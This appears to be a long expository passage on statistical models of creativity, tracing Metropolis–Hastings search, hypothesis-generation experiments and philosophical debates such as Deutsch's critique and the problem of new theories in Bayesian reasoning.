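Bayes' rule divides by a sum over all the hypotheses, and the number of hypotheses can grow very fast. For example, a new word could in principle name any set of objects. Twenty objects form about a million sets, and 300 objects form more sets than there are atoms in the observable universe. With that many sets, a learner could not finish updating the probability of each one after even a single example.

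Theories are harder still to find, because there is no limit to how long a theory can be. In *Unit 3 Debate* (2015), Tomer Ullman and Laura Schulz argued about how people find good ones. Ullman, a cognitive scientist, described a child playing with blocks that look alike, though some are magnets, some metal and some plastic. Memorising which pairs stick together would not help the child with a new block, but a theory could. It might have two kinds of block, which Ullman called "shmagnets" and "shmetals", and three laws: shmagnets stick to each other, shmagnets stick to shmetals, and sticking works both ways. If a new block stuck to a shmetal, the child could conclude that it was a shmagnet and predict how it would behave with all the others.

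A Bayesian model can give a prior probability to every theory that can be written in a formal language, favouring shorter ones. The posterior then shows which theory the child should prefer, given what the blocks do. That is an answer at Marr's computational level. Ullman called it "patently absurd" as an account of the steps a child takes, because the child would have to hold infinitely many theories in mind and adjust them all at once. Ullman proposed instead that the child holds one theory, changes part of it at random, and compares the new version with the old.

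### Blind variation and selective retention

The view that people invent by proposing ideas and selecting among them is much older than Bayesian psychology. The philosopher Alexander Bain published a version in 1855, and in 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell named it blind variation and selective retention. On Campbell's theory, people produce ideas without foreseeing which will succeed, then keep the ones that work. Campbell claimed that this process is fundamental to "all genuine increases in knowledge" (quoted in *Without Miracles*).

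A search can be blind without being random. A fossil hunter who sifts a site square by square follows a strict order, but the search is blind because nobody knows which squares contain fossils. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, admits that his earlier work confused blindness with randomness. That work also called the theory Darwinian, although Campbell had not cited Darwin.

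Simonton now defines blindness using three quantities between 0 and 1, all of which concern one person and one idea. The initial probability p measures how readily the idea comes to mind. The utility u measures how useful it proves to be. The third quantity, v, measures how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand. The idea's creativity is then

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

which is a formal version of multiplying novelty, utility and surprise. An idea is blind to the extent that v is low. An unlikely idea (p = 0.1) that proves very useful (u = 0.9) and about which its creator had an informed hunch (v = 0.5) scores 0.41. The roots that a mathematician gets from the quadratic formula score zero, however odd the numbers look, because the mathematician knew that the formula would work.

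Blindness is therefore a matter of degree. When James Watson was trying to fit the four DNA bases together inside the double helix, he knew that one of four possible combinations had to be right, so v was about 0.25 for each. This answers critics who say that expertise guides creative people. Simonton agrees, and holds that people have to search blindly only where their expertise runs out.

The definition also makes part of the theory impossible to refute. Because 1 − v is a factor in c, an idea can't count as highly creative if its creator knew in advance that it would work. The claim that creative ideas are blind therefore follows from Simonton's definition of "creative". *Without Miracles* raises a similar worry about Campbell's version, but adds that the theory can be stated in a more falsifiable way.

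Simonton does this by predicting that people who don't know which ideas will work will have to produce many of them. He also predicts that later ideas in a series won't be reliably better than earlier ones, and that people will sometimes return to an idea they had put aside. If highly creative people usually got their best ideas on the first try, the theory would be false as a general account of exceptional creativity.

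Simonton finds both surplus ideas and backtracking in Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*, but accepts that single cases can only illustrate the theory. Testing it would take a large, representative sample of well-documented creative episodes. Gabora (2013) disputes that the sketches even illustrate it, arguing that making one sketch changes the criteria by which the artist judges the next. On this view, the sketches never compete under a single standard, as animals of the same generation might.

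### Natural selection and Bayes' rule have the same form

Campbell's theory has no obvious connection with probabilities. Suchow and colleagues supply one by comparing Bayes' rule with the simplest equation for natural selection. Suppose that a population contains several types of animal, that each type has a fitness (the average number of offspring it leaves), and that offspring always belong to the same type as their parents. Then

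share of type i in the next generation = share of type i now × fitness of type i ÷ (the sum of the same product over all the types)

Bayes' rule, in the same layout, is

posterior of hypothesis i = prior of hypothesis i × likelihood of hypothesis i ÷ (the sum of the same product over all the hypotheses)

A type's present share of the population corresponds to the prior, its fitness to the likelihood, and its share in the next generation to the posterior. A hypothesis gains probability if it predicts the evidence better than the hypotheses do on average, just as a type spreads if its fitness is above the population's average.

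Suppose a population has 90 brown beetles and 10 green ones. Each brown beetle leaves one offspring, each green beetle leaves ten, and then the parents die. The next generation has 90 brown beetles and 100 green ones, so 53% are green. The green share rises to 92% in the second generation and 99% in the third. These are also the probabilities that the child learning "fep" gives to "Dalmatian" after one, two and three examples, because the starting proportions and the tenfold advantage are the same.

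Both equations describe selection but leave out how new candidates arise, which matters most for creativity. If a population has no red beetles, selection alone will never produce any, however well they would do, because zero times any fitness is zero. Biologists have to add mutation to explain where new types come from. Likewise, a hypothesis with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero whatever the evidence. A theory of invention therefore needs a further rule for producing candidates.

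The match is also weaker evidence about the mind than it may seem, because it is a mathematical fact that would hold even if nothing in anyone's head resembled a breeding population. The selection equation also updates every type at once, which a mind can't do with infinitely many theories. For creativity, Suchow and colleagues therefore replace the population with a single line of ideas, in which each new idea competes only with the current one.

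### A search that sometimes accepts a worse idea

Their model of this search is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues introduced in 1953 for calculations in physics and W. K. Hastings generalised in 1970. It works as follows:

1. Start with any idea.
2. Propose a new one, usually by changing the current idea, without regard to how good the result will be.
3. Divide the utility of the new idea by the utility of the current one. If the answer is 1 or more, switch to the new idea. If it is less than 1, switch with a probability equal to the answer.
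4. Repeat from step 2.

The second step is blind variation in Campbell's sense, and the third is selective retention.

Suppose there are three ideas in a row, with utilities of 2, 1 and 4. At each step, the searcher tosses a coin to decide whether to consider the idea on the left or right, and stays put if there is nothing on that side.

| Proposed move | New utility ÷ current utility | Chance of accepting |
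|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| From 1 to 2 | 2 | 1 |
| From 1 to 4 | 4 | 1 |
| From 4 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A searcher who started at 2 and accepted only improvements would stay there, because the only way to reach 4 is through 1. Accepting the move from 2 to 1 half the time lets the searcher get to 4. The searcher will also occasionally leave 4, the best idea, but a proposed move from 4 to 1 is accepted only a quarter of the time.

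In the long run, the searcher spends time on each idea in proportion to its utility: 2/7 on the idea with utility 2, 1/7 on the one with utility 1, and 4/7 on the one with utility 4. This is because the searcher accepts every proposal to move from utility 1 to utility 4 but only a quarter of the proposals to move back, so moves in the two directions balance only if the searcher is at 4 four times as often as at 1.

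This example has symmetrical proposals, but in general some ideas are easier to stumble on than others. The full algorithm corrects for this. Write U for utility and Q(x → y) for the probability of proposing y when the current idea is x. The ratio in step 3 becomes

U(new) × Q(new → current) ÷ (U(current) × Q(current → new))

so that an idea doesn't get extra visits just because it comes up often.

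If the ideas are hypotheses and the utility of each is its prior times its likelihood, the searcher will visit hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probabilities. The searcher never has to compute the unmanageable sum in Bayes' rule, because it is the same for the two hypotheses being compared and cancels out of the ratio. A mind could approximate Bayesian inference this way while considering only two hypotheses at a time.

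Whether this procedure is Bayesian inference depends on what the utility is. If the ideas are designs for a game and the utility is how much fun they would be, the procedure draws designs in proportion to fun without anyone revising a belief in light of evidence. One can still call this inference by treating "the game is fun" as though the designer had already observed it, but that stretches the word's meaning. So a random search with two stages may be a good model of creativity without being Bayesian in any interesting sense. The guarantee about long-run proportions also assumes that the utilities stay fixed during the search, which Gabora denies in Picasso's case.

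### Finding a word that links three others

The psychologist Sarnoff Mednick published the remote associates test in 1962 as a measure of creativity. People see three words and have to find a fourth that goes with all of them. For "falling", "actor" and "dust", the answer is "star". In *Empirical Evidence for Markov Chain Monte Carlo in Memory Search* (2014), Bourgin, Abbott and colleagues used this test to study whether people search their memories the way the algorithm does.

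They could compare the model with unusually detailed data from an earlier study, in which 56 people tried 25 of these problems, with two minutes for each, and typed every word they considered. The model searches a network of 5,018 words, built by asking many people what each word brought to mind. It starts from one of the three cues and proposes a word linked to the current one. A word's utility is higher when fewer links, on average, separate it from the three cues. A word counts as a guess if it is close enough to a cue, and after each guess there is a 30% chance that the search will start again from a cue.

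The model solved 27% of the problems on average, and people solved 42%. Problems that were hard for people were only somewhat harder for the model. The correlation was 0.30, and with 25 problems, one at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven.

The wrong guesses are better evidence because they show how people searched. People's guesses clustered around one cue at a time, and each guess tended to resemble the one before it. Guesses became more like the final answer at about the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong, so people don't seem to have been getting steadily closer to the solution. The model reproduced all these patterns. Its success rates also matched people's better than those of a walk that moved between linked words without comparing their utilities. Across various settings, the average correlation with people's success rates was 0.24 for the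 model and −0.08 for the walk.

This is some support for the mechanistic claim, but the searches' success depends heavily on the network. When Bourgin and colleagues shuffled the strengths of the links between words, both kinds of search did far worse. They also chose the settings, including the 30% chance of restarting, to best fit the human data. *Mental Sampling in Multimodal Representations* argues more broadly that people don't search their memories with a simple algorithm of this kind. It starts from the premise that related concepts lie in patches separated by large gaps, which a search that moves only to near neighbours will seldom cross.

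Finally, each problem has one right answer that the tester already knows, so the test may show how people find a distant association but not how they recognise a good idea when nobody has set the standard.

### Thinking of a hypothesis and judging one

If people propose ideas and then evaluate them, it should be possible to change one stage without changing the other. Bonawitz and Griffiths tried this with 40 students in *Deconfounding Hypothesis Generation and Evaluation in Bayesian Models* (2010). The students learned about six blocks, some of which lit up when they touched others. The blocks had a hidden order of strength, and stronger blocks lit weaker ones. Beforehand, half the students read a story in which teachers worked out who would win a playground game by lining the children up by height. The other half read the same story with shirt colour in place of height.

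Thirteen of the 20 students who had read about height worked out the rule, compared with 7 of the 20 others. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058). The students who had read about height also did better at predicting which blocks would light up, and that difference was significant. Bonawitz and Griffiths then showed everyone four possible rules and asked for ratings from 1 to 7. The two groups rated the correct rule about equally (5.3 and 5.6) and well above the wrong ones. Even the students who had failed to think of the correct rule preferred it when they saw it. The story seems to have helped people think of the rule without making it any more plausible to them.

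Bonawitz and Griffiths also analysed a learner who thinks of some hypotheses, each with its own probability of coming to mind, and applies Bayes' rule to those alone. The learner's choices will look Bayesian, but with an apparent prior proportional to each hypothesis's real plausibility times its chance of coming to mind. If two rules are equally plausible but one comes to mind three times as often, its apparent prior will be 0.75. If the experimenter lists both rules, its apparent prior will fall to 0.5. So modellers who estimate a prior from what people invent may be measuring what comes to mind easily rather than what people find likely.

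Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2016), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, use the same distinction to explain the old puzzle of why people sometimes reason almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires and sometimes make systematic mistakes. People do well when the experimenter lists the hypotheses but badly when they have to think of them themselves. Dasgupta and colleagues propose that people sample hypotheses by a random process that would converge on the true posterior if it continued forever, but stop after a few samples because time and attention are limited.

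In the row of three ideas, stopping early produces bias. A searcher who starts at 2 has a 13% chance of being at 4 after two steps and a 33% chance after five, compared with 57% in the long run. The starting point therefore affects the answer, though it should matter less the longer people search. This could explain anchoring, in which people's estimates stay too close to the first number they considered. Dasgupta and colleagues report that their model reproduces this and several other known biases. In two experiments, they also confirmed a prediction that people would judge the probability of a group of possibilities as too high or too low, depending on which members the question mentioned.

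Neither account explains how a particular hypothesis comes to mind. Bramley, Rothe and colleagues compared two possible explanations in *Grounding Compositional Hypothesis Generation in Specific Instances* (2018), using a game based on Zendo. Thirty people tried to discover hidden rules about arrangements of coloured cones, such as "there's a red" or "a blue touches a red". For each rule, they saw one arrangement that obeyed it, built and tested seven more, and then predicted which of eight new arrangements obeyed it.

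One model draws rules from a general prior, building them at random using a logical grammar. The grammar can express any rule in the game, but many of the rules generated are useless, since about 20% are true of everything ("all cones are red or not red") and 15% contradict themselves. The other model starts from an arrangement that obeyed the rule, selects one or two cones, and expands a true statement about them into a rule that the arrangement satisfies.

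The model that built rules from cases fitted people's predictions better overall, even though Bramley and colleagues had tuned the grammar's probabilities to the participants' own data. It also made more accurate predictions when each model could generate at most 100 rules. With 10,000 rules, the general prior was slightly more accurate (72% against 70%), so starting from cases mainly helps a mind that can't consider many possibilities. The evidence about individuals is weak, however, because a coin-flipping model best described 17 of the 30 people, while building from cases best described 10 and the general prior 3.

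Age may also affect how people search. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has proposed that children search more widely than adults, who keep closer to ideas that have worked before. In statistics, a setting called temperature controls how readily a search accepts worse ideas. The searcher raises the utility ratio to the power of 1 divided by the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the chance of accepting a move from an idea with utility 4 to one with utility 1 is 0.25, as before. At a temperature of 2 it is 0.5, and at 0.5 it is about 0.06. On Gopnik's view, children search at a high temperature, which falls as they age.

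Some of the evidence comes from an experiment that Gopnik published in 2014 with Christopher Lucas, Sophie Bridgers and Thomas Griffiths. Preschool children and adults tried to work out which objects could set off a machine. Some first saw evidence that the machine needed two of the right objects at once. When they later saw ambiguous evidence about new objects, the children were more willing than the adults to apply this unusual rule. The adults tended to assume that one object was enough. But children might do this because they search more widely or because they start with weaker expectations about how machines work. Bonawitz and Griffiths showed that it is hard to distinguish these explanations using only people's conclusions.

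### Whether random search is too slow

Laura Schulz, a developmental psychologist, told Ullman that random changes to a theory could not explain how quickly children come up with sensible ideas. When Schulz's daughter was about three and a half, she heard an announcement on a plane that passengers must turn off their phones, and she immediately explained that it's too noisy to hear when the plane takes off. This is wrong, but it would explain the rule if it were true. Almost any other idea she could have put together from what she knew about planes and phones, such as that both are made of metal, would have explained nothing, so random changes would rarely have produced a useful answer.

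Schulz answers that people use the form of the problem to narrow the search. Someone who asks "who?" wants a person and someone who asks "when?" wants a time, so nobody wondering who Christopher Columbus was would consider "1492". Besides facts about planes and phones, the girl knew that she had to explain why one of them had to be off while the other was in use. Schulz compares random search to looking for a shape all over a picture after hearing that it is in the lower left-hand corner. She calls her proposal a "friendly amendment" because she accepts that people may search at random once they have narrowed the space.

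To test this, Schulz and colleagues showed children a machine with some parts that moved smoothly, such as a rolling ball, and others that moved in jumps, such as a peg that went in and out. On a screen, a ball either glided or jumped from bottom to top. The children had not seen which part caused which effect, but they tended to match smooth parts with smooth effects and jumpy parts with jumpy ones. In another experiment, children matched lights that varied periodically with insects whose number of spots rose and fell, and lights that changed steadily with insects that kept getting faster. Schulz acknowledged that the children chose among answers the experimenters supplied. By Bonawitz and Griffiths's distinction, the experiments are therefore better evidence about how children evaluate ideas than about how they think of them.

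Ullman largely agreed that blind search through one infinite space would not work, and offered several remedies. The simplest is to search faster. Steven Piantadosi had used graphics processors to test roughly a million proposals per second, and people may likewise reject a great many ideas before becoming aware of any. Schulz replied that this might be true but nobody knew. Another remedy, from Owen Lewis, resembles Bramley and colleagues' model. When a new example contradicts the current theory, the program proposes only changes that would accommodate it.

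Eyal Dechter's remedy is to save useful parts. His program designed electronic circuits from a single basic component, and whenever a combination proved useful, it became a new component. Designs that had required a long series of lucky steps then took only a few.

Ullman's last suggestion was to build a small space for each question out of relevant examples. To invent titles for romantic dramas, he wrote a simple program that strung together words from the titles of existing films. He read some of its titles to an audience, mixed with titles that people had made up, and asked which were which. The audience was often right but couldn't agree about "Legend of Paris", which the program had generated. Ullman admitted leaving out the program's worst titles, including "Legend of Legend".

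The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm is compatible with all these remedies and with Schulz's amendment. Its long-run guarantee holds for any way of proposing ideas, as long as every idea in the space remains possible, because the algorithm corrects for proposals that favour some ideas over others. Better proposals speed up the search without changing its long-run result. (Whether a search can find an idea outside its space is a separate problem.) So the algorithm doesn't settle the dispute, which is about how people come to make good proposals.

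Schulz thought that Ullman's title generator would work only where there were examples to copy. She had asked the audience how manufacturers might put stripes on peppermints. Knowing about other sweets doesn't help much, but one might guess that a pendulum sprays colour as it swings back and forth. The guess is probably wrong, but a person can reach it by thinking about the question, because stripes repeat at regular intervals and so does a pendulum's swing.

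## Whether Bayesian updating can produce a new hypothesis

Ullman and Schulz disagreed about how people come up with sensible ideas, but both assumed that a person has to think of an idea before weighing it against the evidence. Some critics think that if this is true, a statistical account of creativity fails. If Bayes' rule applies only to ideas a person already has, they argue, it may explain how people judge ideas but not how people come up with them.

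### Deutsch's argument

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that Bayesian updating "cannot generate novel guesses about the purpose of an action". It can only adjust the guesses that someone already has, or choose among them. He makes this argument while discussing how early humans learned skills from one another. Someone watches another person cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling to put in it. Deutsch argues that nobody can imitate unfamiliar behaviour this complex without understanding what each step is for. The watcher can't see a purpose and so has to guess it. Most guesses are wrong at first, so the watcher also needs a way to correct them.

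The general argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Updating by Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among hypotheses that the thinker already holds.
2. Creativity supplies hypotheses that the thinker does not yet hold.
3. So updating is not creativity.

The first premise holds because Bayes' rule takes a list of hypotheses with their probabilities and returns the same list with new probabilities. The second holds because a creative idea must be new, at least to the person who has it. The conclusion is hard to avoid if "holding" a hypothesis means having thought of it. Fei Xu, whose word-learning experiments are a standard success of the Bayesian approach, agrees with Mark Fedyk that Bayesian reasoning only sorts existing ideas.

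Deutsch's 2012 essay *Creative blocks* adds the example of programmers who want a computer to explain dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity astronomers detect. They begin by listing the explanations they would accept. If the program later produces one of these, the explanation won't be new, because the programmers must have thought of it to list it.

But the programmers may not need a list. In *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion of the essay on the web forum LessWrong, one reader suggested a program that generates hypotheses at random, works out their consequences and compares them with the data. Another replied that this would be unworkable without some sense of which explanations were promising, just as nobody would build a Go program that considered every possible sequence of moves. Ullman and Schulz have much the same dispute. Whoever is right about the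 speed, the random generator supplies the hypotheses in such a program, so the example doesn't show that updating can produce a new one.

The essay also uses the calendar to argue against the idea that people derive theories by assuming that the future will be like the past. Deutsch had seen thousands of dates that began with "19" and none that didn't, yet was not surprised when they started to begin with "20". This is a weak argument against statistical learning in general. One LessWrong reader pointed out that a learner who had seen all the years from 1900 to 1999 could notice how the digits count up and infer that 2000 could plausibly come next.

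The example better illustrates the first premise. One hypothesis is that every year begins with "19", and another is that years count up one at a time. Both give every date seen before 2000 a probability of 1, so those dates favor neither. On 1 January 2000, someone who has thought of both will drop the "19" hypothesis and become certain of the other. Someone who has thought only of the "19" hypothesis gave the new date a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule now requires dividing zero by zero. The date has refuted that person's only hypothesis, and updating provides no replacement.

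### Popper on having ideas and testing them

Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper (1959), who in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* separated the invention of theories from their testing and thought that only testing was a matter for logic. How a musical theme or a scientific theory occurs to someone may interest psychologists, Popper argued, but it has no bearing on whether the theory is sound. He held that there is "no such thing as a logical method of having new ideas" and that every discovery contains "an irrational element". He quoted Einstein as saying that no logical path leads to the most general laws of physics and that only intuition can reach them.

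How people get ideas may still have an explanation. Popper left that question to "empirical psychology", which is what researchers who model creativity do. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm shows that a process can be explained without being logical. Its next proposal doesn't follow from any evidence, but four short steps describe the whole procedure. Popper's irrational element could be just a random change to an old idea.

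Popper also made the much more radical claim that evidence never makes a theory true or even probable. Scientists deduce predictions from a theory and compare them with what happens, and a theory that passes has merely survived so far. Deutsch agrees, and defends a Popperian approach to knowledge against a Bayesian one in the Mindscape podcast episode *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*. If they are right, Bayesian models are wrong about how to evaluate ideas as well as incomplete about where ideas come from. The argument about new hypotheses doesn't depend on this, because someone could accept both its premises and still regard Bayes' rule as the perfect way to weigh theories.

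Deutsch also offers no rival explanation of how guesses arise. He says people create knowledge by alternating creative conjecture with creative criticism, but this is proposal and evaluation again, and he gives no mechanism for either.

### The problem of new theories

In Bayesian updating, a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero, however well it fits the evidence. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised people to give a probability of zero only to logical falsehoods. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

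Cromwell's rule can't help with a theory that nobody has thought of, because nobody can reserve a small probability for it. Such a theory has no prior. In *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016), Wenmackers and Romeijn point out that this has the same effect as a prior of zero. The probabilities of the theories under consideration already add up to 1, which leaves nothing for any other theory.

Philosophers of science call this the problem of new theories. Clark Glymour raised it in 1980 and John Earman took it up in 1992. Suppose a scientist is considering two theories, A and B, and gives each a prior of 0.5. An experiment then produces a result that had a probability of 0.01 under A and 0.02 under B. By Bayes' rule, A now has a probability of 0.33 and B has 0.67. The scientist is fairly confident of B, although the result was very unlikely under B.

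The scientist then thinks of theory C, which would have given the result a probability of 0.9. Suppose the scientist decides that C deserved a prior of 0.1 all along, and shrinks the priors of A and B proportionally to make room.

| Theory | Revised prior | Probability of the result | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.0045 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
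| C | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.87 |

B falls from 0.67 to 0.09 without any new experiment. This seems a reasonable response to a good new theory, but Bayes' rule accounts for only part of it. Once the scientist has chosen the revised priors, the rule determines the last column. It doesn't produce C, give C a prior of 0.1, or require A and B to shrink equally. C's posterior depends heavily on its prior, and would be 0.98 with a prior of 0.5, 0.38 with a prior of 0.01, and 0.06 with a prior of 0.001.

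The calculation also cheats slightly, because it treats the result as if the scientist had not yet seen it. By the time C occurs to the scientist, the result is already certain and has a probability of 1 whichever theory is true. If E is the result, then

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) ÷ P(E) = 1 × P(C) ÷ 1 = P(C)

so E can't raise the probability of C. Glymour called this the problem of old evidence. It is awkward because scientists often count old evidence in favour of new theories. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity gave the right figure, physicists took this as strong support.

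Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that in such cases scientists learn that the theory implies the old evidence. Einstein knew about Mercury's orbit but had to do the calculation to find out that general relativity fitted it. Wenmackers and Romeijn are sympathetic to this approach but note that it assumes the new theory already has a probability. It therefore cannot solve the problem of new theories.

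One could reply that a perfect reasoner would have every theory in mind from the start. According to Aronowitz's *The Problem of New Theories*, Glymour foresaw the reply that "an ideal Bayesian would never suffer the embarrassment of a novel theory". Glymour thought this reply defeated the purpose, since Bayesians wanted to explain how scientists argue, and even the best scientists have to think of new theories. Leonard Savage, who laid the foundations of modern Bayesian decision theory in 1954, had already accepted a limit of this kind. His theory applies to a "small world" of possibilities that someone has picked out, and he could state no general rules for picking it.

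### Leaving room for something else

One repair is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", to the list. The scientist might give A and B priors of 0.4 each and the catch-all 0.2. After thinking of C, the scientist can take its prior of 0.1 out of the catch-all and leave the priors of A and B unchanged. Earman called this "shaving off" a new theory.

But the catch-all needs a likelihood as well as a prior, and nobody knows how probable the result would be if some unknown theory were true. The catch-all's posterior is 0.02 if that probability is 0.001, and 0.89 if it is 0.5. The scientist therefore can't say how probable A and B are either, because all the probabilities have to add up to 1.

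Earman also worried that each new theory takes its share from a shrinking reserve, so later theories start with smaller and smaller priors. If each one took half of what remained of the scientist's 0.2, the tenth would start with about 0.0002 just because it came late. He doubted, too, that shaving off adequately describes scientific revolutions, in which the new theory is radically different from anything before it.

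Wenmackers and Romeijn respond by leaving the catch-all's probability unspecified, an approach they call open-minded Bayesianism. They illustrate it with a food inspector who wants to know whether a restaurant kitchen is clean. The inspector assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen is clean and a 20% chance if it is dirty. The inspector orders five dishes, and all of them test positive. This had a 1 in 10 billion chance of happening if the kitchen is clean and a 1 in 3,125 chance if it is dirty, so if the inspector began by thinking the two equally likely, a dirty kitchen is now 3.2 million times as probable as a clean one. The inspector then realizes that the test strips might be contaminated, in which case every dish would test positive. If this hypothesis gets the same prior as the others, it is 3,125 times as probable as a dirty kitchen.

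These ratios don't depend on the catch-all, because its unknown share cancels when the inspector divides one probability by another. This also answers Earman's worry about the shrinking reserve, because if the reserve's size is unspecified, its shrinking doesn't fix the next theory's prior. But the inspector can now only compare hypotheses. The inspector can conclude that contaminated strips are much more probable than a dirty kitchen, but not how probable they are. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limitation, and their inspector's beliefs are all conditional on the truth being among the hypotheses under consideration.

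Allowing old evidence to count in favour of new hypotheses also has a drawback. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 30 times, then proposes that the coin was bound to land exactly as it did and will land heads next time. This hypothesis gives the 30 tosses a probability of 1, whereas the fair-coin hypothesis gives them a probability of about one in a billion. Even with a prior of one in a million, the contrived hypothesis ends up about a thousand times as probable as the true one. If the next toss refutes it, the person can propose another. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's version loses a classic guarantee of Bayesian learning, that the learner's predictions will eventually match those of the true hypothesis. An endless supply of hypotheses tailored to past data can keep the predictions from converging.

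The same paper restores a version of the guarantee by requiring each new hypothesis to give past data the same probability the learner had given them. C would have to give the scientist's result a probability of 0.015, which is what the scientist expected from A and B together. C would then keep its prior of 0.1 and gain only from later results. This protects the scientist from theories devised to fit known results, but it also denies C credit for explaining the result. A scientist who thought of C in order to fit the result should perhaps accept this, but one who had independent reasons for C probably should not.

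### Becoming aware of a new possibility

Economists treat the same problem as one of growing awareness, since people often have to decide before they have thought of all the possible outcomes. In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule they called reverse Bayesianism. It requires existing possibilities to keep their relative probabilities when a new one appears, just as Bayes' rule does for the remaining possibilities when one is eliminated. The three-theory example followed this rule when A and B kept equal priors after C arrived. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2018) generalised the result to cases where a discovery rules out something that had seemed possible.

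In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be sensible in the limited cases for which its supporters designed it, but deny that it holds generally. They imagine someone who sees their partner enter their best friend's house after the partner said they had to work late. The person suspects an affair. Another friend then suggests that the two might have been planning a surprise birthday party, which had not occurred to the person. This new possibility makes an affair less probable relative to an ordinary, warm friendship, so the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities has changed. Similarly, physicists changed their relative confidence in different hypotheses about the speed of light once Einstein introduced the special theory of relativity.

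The surprise party adds a possibility to the list, which Steele and Stefánsson call expansion. Awareness can also grow by refinement, when someone splits an old possibility into finer ones. Their example is a cinema that shows one foreign film each evening, either a thriller or a comedy. A customer with poor French and German realises that the film's language might be easy or difficult. The customer thinks the owner is simple-minded and would choose a film in easy language, and associates easy language with thrillers. Suppose the customer had thought a thriller and a comedy equally likely, but now gives easy language a probability of 0.8, and gives a thriller 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.4 if it is difficult. The probability of a thriller rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64, so the ratio of its probability to that of a comedy changes from one to one to nearly two to one.

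A defender of the rule might say that the customer should have expected an easy film from the start and was only correcting careless reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the customer had most of what the inference needed but had not considered that language varies in difficulty. Another defence divides the episode into two steps. The customer first adds the new possibility while keeping the old ratios, and then learns something that changes them. But the customer has received no further information that could explain the second step. Steele and Stefánsson call this step an "odd, spontaneous learning event", which seems right.

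Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule separates the beliefs that a new idea should change from those it should leave alone. Suppose a scientist gives hypotheses A and B equal priors, then thinks of C. If thinking of C makes her notice an assumption that A also relies on, A and B might no longer deserve equal priors. They treat the growth of awareness as replacing the whole set of possibilities with a new one, in which the ratio between any two probabilities may change. This fits their examples well, but as Aronowitz observes, an account that allows so many changes is difficult to refute.

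Steele and Stefánsson also deny that rational people must always keep a catch-all in reserve, because defining "everything else" would require some grasp of the full set of possibilities, including those a person can't describe. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends catch-alls and argues that ordinary Bayesianism suits growing awareness very well, because becoming aware of something means getting better at telling possibilities apart. The cinema customer would then have learned to distinguish more finely between possibilities that were already there.

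### Absorbing an idea and arriving at one

Aronowitz distinguishes two problems that these debates tend to conflate. The accommodation problem is how to revise one's beliefs once a new theory has appeared. The learning problem is how a person arrives at a new theory, and whether some ways of doing so are better than others. The catch-all, open-minded Bayesianism and reverse Bayesianism all address accommodation. Wenmackers and Romeijn treat the decision to introduce a new theory as "completely external to the model". Steele and Stefánsson likewise start when the friend mentions the party, and don't ask how the friend thought of it.

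Updating can at least suggest that a new idea is needed. The food inspector had reason to look for another explanation because five infected dishes were very unlikely on both hypotheses. A low probability alone is not enough, since any particular sequence of 30 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about one in a billion. Wenmackers and Romeijn add that the inspector could have received evidence that fitted the hypotheses much better, such as five clean dishes. Every sequence of tosses fits a fair coin equally well. But knowing that an explanation may be missing doesn't give the inspector the idea of suspecting the test strips.

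Aronowitz suspects that nobody can solve the accommodation problem without solving part of the learning problem. People get some theories by careful reasoning, some from other people and some by luck. Kepler, for example, seems to have built a physical theory in stages by analogy. A new theory should get more or less credit depending partly on its origin, as the tailor-made hypotheses about the coin suggest. If Bayesians don't treat acquiring theories as part of rationality, they leave out information they need to assign the prior.

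Aronowitz considers several proposals about where theories come from. The psychologist Susan Carey argues that children first approach a new subject with concepts they already have, which fit it poorly, and then transform those concepts as evidence accumulates. Tenenbaum and colleagues propose that people have abstract knowledge of what theories are like, for instance that things in a domain might form a tree or fall into groups with a common cause. People can use this knowledge to generate particular theories and estimate how likely each is. Other researchers study how much random exploration a person or a scientific community should allow. Aronowitz thinks none of these is a full solution, because the first two assume that the thinker already has the crucial prior knowledge.

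Abstract knowledge does solve part of the problem, though. In the plant example, Jern and Kemp's learner can assign a probability to a 26 cm species before anyone has seen or imagined one. The learner gets this prior from experience, whereas the scientist had to pick 0.1 for theory C. This works because the new species is the same kind of thing as the old ones. Past theories are much less useful for setting the prior of a theory unlike any before it.

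### How much the objection damages the statistical account

The objection defeats the claim that updating alone can explain creativity. It would be unfair to attribute this claim to researchers who model invention, because their models also generate hypotheses, for example by drawing a new species or changing a theory at random. Defenders can accept both of Deutsch's premises and reply that these concern only one component of a Bayesian model.

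Deutsch could answer that this concedes the point, since the generator now produces the new ideas and Bayes' rule is only used to evaluate them. How fair that is depends on where the generator's tendencies come from, and in Jern and Kemp's model they come from updating. If the known species had averaged 10, 50 and 90 cm, the learner would have invented very different plants. Updating doesn't produce the new species, but it shapes the distribution they are drawn from, so what the learner has inferred from experience helps explain why one idea is more likely than another.

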